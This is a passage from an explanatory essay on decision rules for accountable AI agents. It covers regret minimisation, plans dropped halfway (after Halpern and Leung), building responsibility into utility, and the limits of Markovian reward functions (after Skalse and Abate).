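This explains why the complaints change, but it does not make C a good choice. With E available, some other strategy does better than C on average, whatever the chance of help. A beats C above 50%, E beats it below 50%, and at exactly 50% B averages 5.5 tasks to C's 5. Before E was available, someone who thought help unlikely could have defended C, but now no estimate of the chance of help supports choosing it.

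C even does worse than a lottery between B and E. A robot that follows B three times out of four and E otherwise averages 5.25 tasks with a helpful worker and 5.5 with an obstructive one. The excuse test of Parker and colleagues does not detect this because it compares C only with single strategies. But the test is more stable in another way, because a new option can remove a strategy's excuse only by dominating that strategy. Adding E therefore leaves A, B and C as excusable as before.

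Because regret depends on the options, whoever writes the list of options has some control over the choice. A supplier who wanted the robot to choose C could add E to the list. Beckers and colleagues describe a disagreement over which options to count when a self-driving car, finding a stationary car ahead, steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. If its only other option was to crash into the stationary car, its choice spared him a worse injury. Bob claims that with a warning he could have taken over and swerved to safety. The manufacturer had left that option out because it assumed drivers need ten seconds to react, and the crash was eight seconds away. If Bob is right about his driving, adding the option makes the injury much harder to justify.

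### Dropping a plan halfway

An agent's options also shrink as it acts, which can lead one that minimises regret to abandon its plan. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) gives the example of a student with an exam in two days that may be easy or hard. Each day of play is worth 2 points to her. Studying on both days gains her 5 points if the exam is hard, and not studying at all loses her 3.

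| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Play, then study | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Play both days | 4 | 1 | 4 |

She plans to play on the first day and study on the second. By the second morning, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that option from the comparison, the best possible result with a hard exam falls from 5 to 2. The largest possible regret is then 2 for studying (if the exam is easy) and 1 for playing (if it is hard). So she plays again, following a plan she had rejected, even though she has learned nothing new about the exam.

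If she keeps the lost option in the comparison, studying still has a regret of 3 and playing a regret of 4, so she sticks to her plan. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent who does this always sticks to her plan if she learns nothing along the way. Each plan's regret stays the same, so the plan with the smallest regret remains the best of those still possible.

New information can undo this. Halpern and Leung also study a rule that averages regret under several probability estimates, which the agent trusts to different degrees. Under this rule, a student who keeps comparing against lost options may plan to study on the second day, then learn whether the exam is hard and prefer to play either way.

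An agent that considers only its remaining options, as some economists think it should, will sometimes have to break its plan. Halpern and Leung show this with two problems that offer the same choices after the first step but different choices before it. The best overall plan requires a different second step in each, and an agent that has forgotten the earlier options cannot tell which problem it is in.

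It seems right for an accountable agent to keep lost options in the comparison, because a critic can still ask on the second day why the student did not study on the first. Parker and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing complete strategies once, at the start, but a robot that replans during a shift would have to store the options it had that morning.

The student could instead predict that she will change her mind. She would ignore the plan to play and then study, since she knows she won't carry it out, and compare only the other two plans. With these numbers, both have a largest regret of 4.

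An agent that maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities in the standard way never has this problem. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) cites Epstein and Le Breton's result that, under minimal assumptions, essentially every other rule has it. Halpern and Leung later found conditions on an agent's beliefs under which their regret rule avoids the problem, but they note that a well-known condition of this kind often fails in practice.

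### Writing responsibility into the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can accept many of these judgments without giving up the theory, because utility can depend on more than how many patients survive or how many tasks get done. "Died of the disease" and "died of the treatment but would have lived without it" can be separate outcomes with different utilities. Richens and colleagues' agent, which subtracts λ times the harm, maximises an expected utility of this kind.

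The same method can reproduce the switch from B to C. Suppose the chance of help is 40%, and the robot's utility is the number of tasks done minus twice the square of its regret. Without E, B has an expected utility of −3.2 and C has −15. With E, B has −45.2, C has −45, and every other strategy does worse. A robot that maximises this utility therefore chooses B without E and C with it. The regret must be squared, because a penalty proportional to regret would rank the strategies in the same order as average performance.

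The drawback is that the value of a result now depends on options the agent did not take. To judge how good five finished tasks are, we need to know what else the robot could have done and how the worker behaved. The theory also rules out much less. If utility may depend on anything, including the list of options, almost any pattern of choices maximises some utility function, so the switch from B to C is no longer evidence of a mistake.

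Savage's theorem becomes harder to apply as well. It requires the agent to have preferences over imaginary acts that can assign any outcome to any state of the world. One such act would produce "five tasks done when ten were possible" in a state where only five were possible, which makes no sense.

The defender can also point out that the regret rule makes the robot finish fewer tasks. If the 80% estimate is reliable, choosing B over A already loses 1.6 tasks a shift. Once E is available, the rule selects C, which finishes three fewer tasks a shift than A. The robot therefore loses another 1.4 tasks a shift because of an option it never uses.

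### What a reward function can express

Many artificial agents learn from rewards, so a designer who wants to include responsibility in the utility may have to express it as a reward function, which typically assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent learns a policy that maximises the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* that many goals cannot be expressed with such a function.

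Their first result concerns agents with several objectives, each with its own reward function. A single reward function can rank all policies in the intended order only if that order comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes strict priorities such as those among Anna's duties. Suppose keeping the fire exit clear is worth 1,000 points and each cleaning task is worth one. Lowering the chance of a blocked exit by 0.1 percentage points is then worth one point, so Anna would give it up to finish five tasks. With a larger weight on the exit, she would still make such a trade, but only for a smaller reduction in risk. For similar reasons, a single reward function cannot rank policies by their worst objective or by how many thresholds they meet.

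Skalse and Abate also consider what they call modal tasks, in which success depends partly on what the agent could have done. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. A reward for returning would not express this, because the agent may satisfy the instruction without ever going back. If the building never changed, a designer could list the places from which the robot cannot return and penalise entering them, but locking a door would make the list wrong. A fixed list of penalties for passive responsibility and regret would have the same weakness, because they also depend on what the agent could have done.

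These limits depend on Skalse and Abate's strict definition of expressing a task, which requires the reward function to rank every pair of policies correctly. If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank highest, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable reward function exists. For example, it could give a point for each action the policy would take. But a designer who could write that function would already know what the agent should do. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward function must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

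They also require the reward function to use the same description of the world as the original task. A designer who adds a record of past events to each state can reward more things, including the total number of tasks done. To reward low regret, the designer would also have to include what the robot could have achieved against the same worker. The robot can only estimate this from a model of how the worker would have responded.

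Skalse and Abate suggest specialised learning algorithms for goals that no single reward function captures. One existing approach changes the reward during training. Cao and colleagues, for example, adjust a penalty until their agents stay within a shared limit. A fixed reward function generally cannot rank all policies first by whether they respect such a limit and then by performance, but adjusting the penalty can still lead training to a good policy that respects it.
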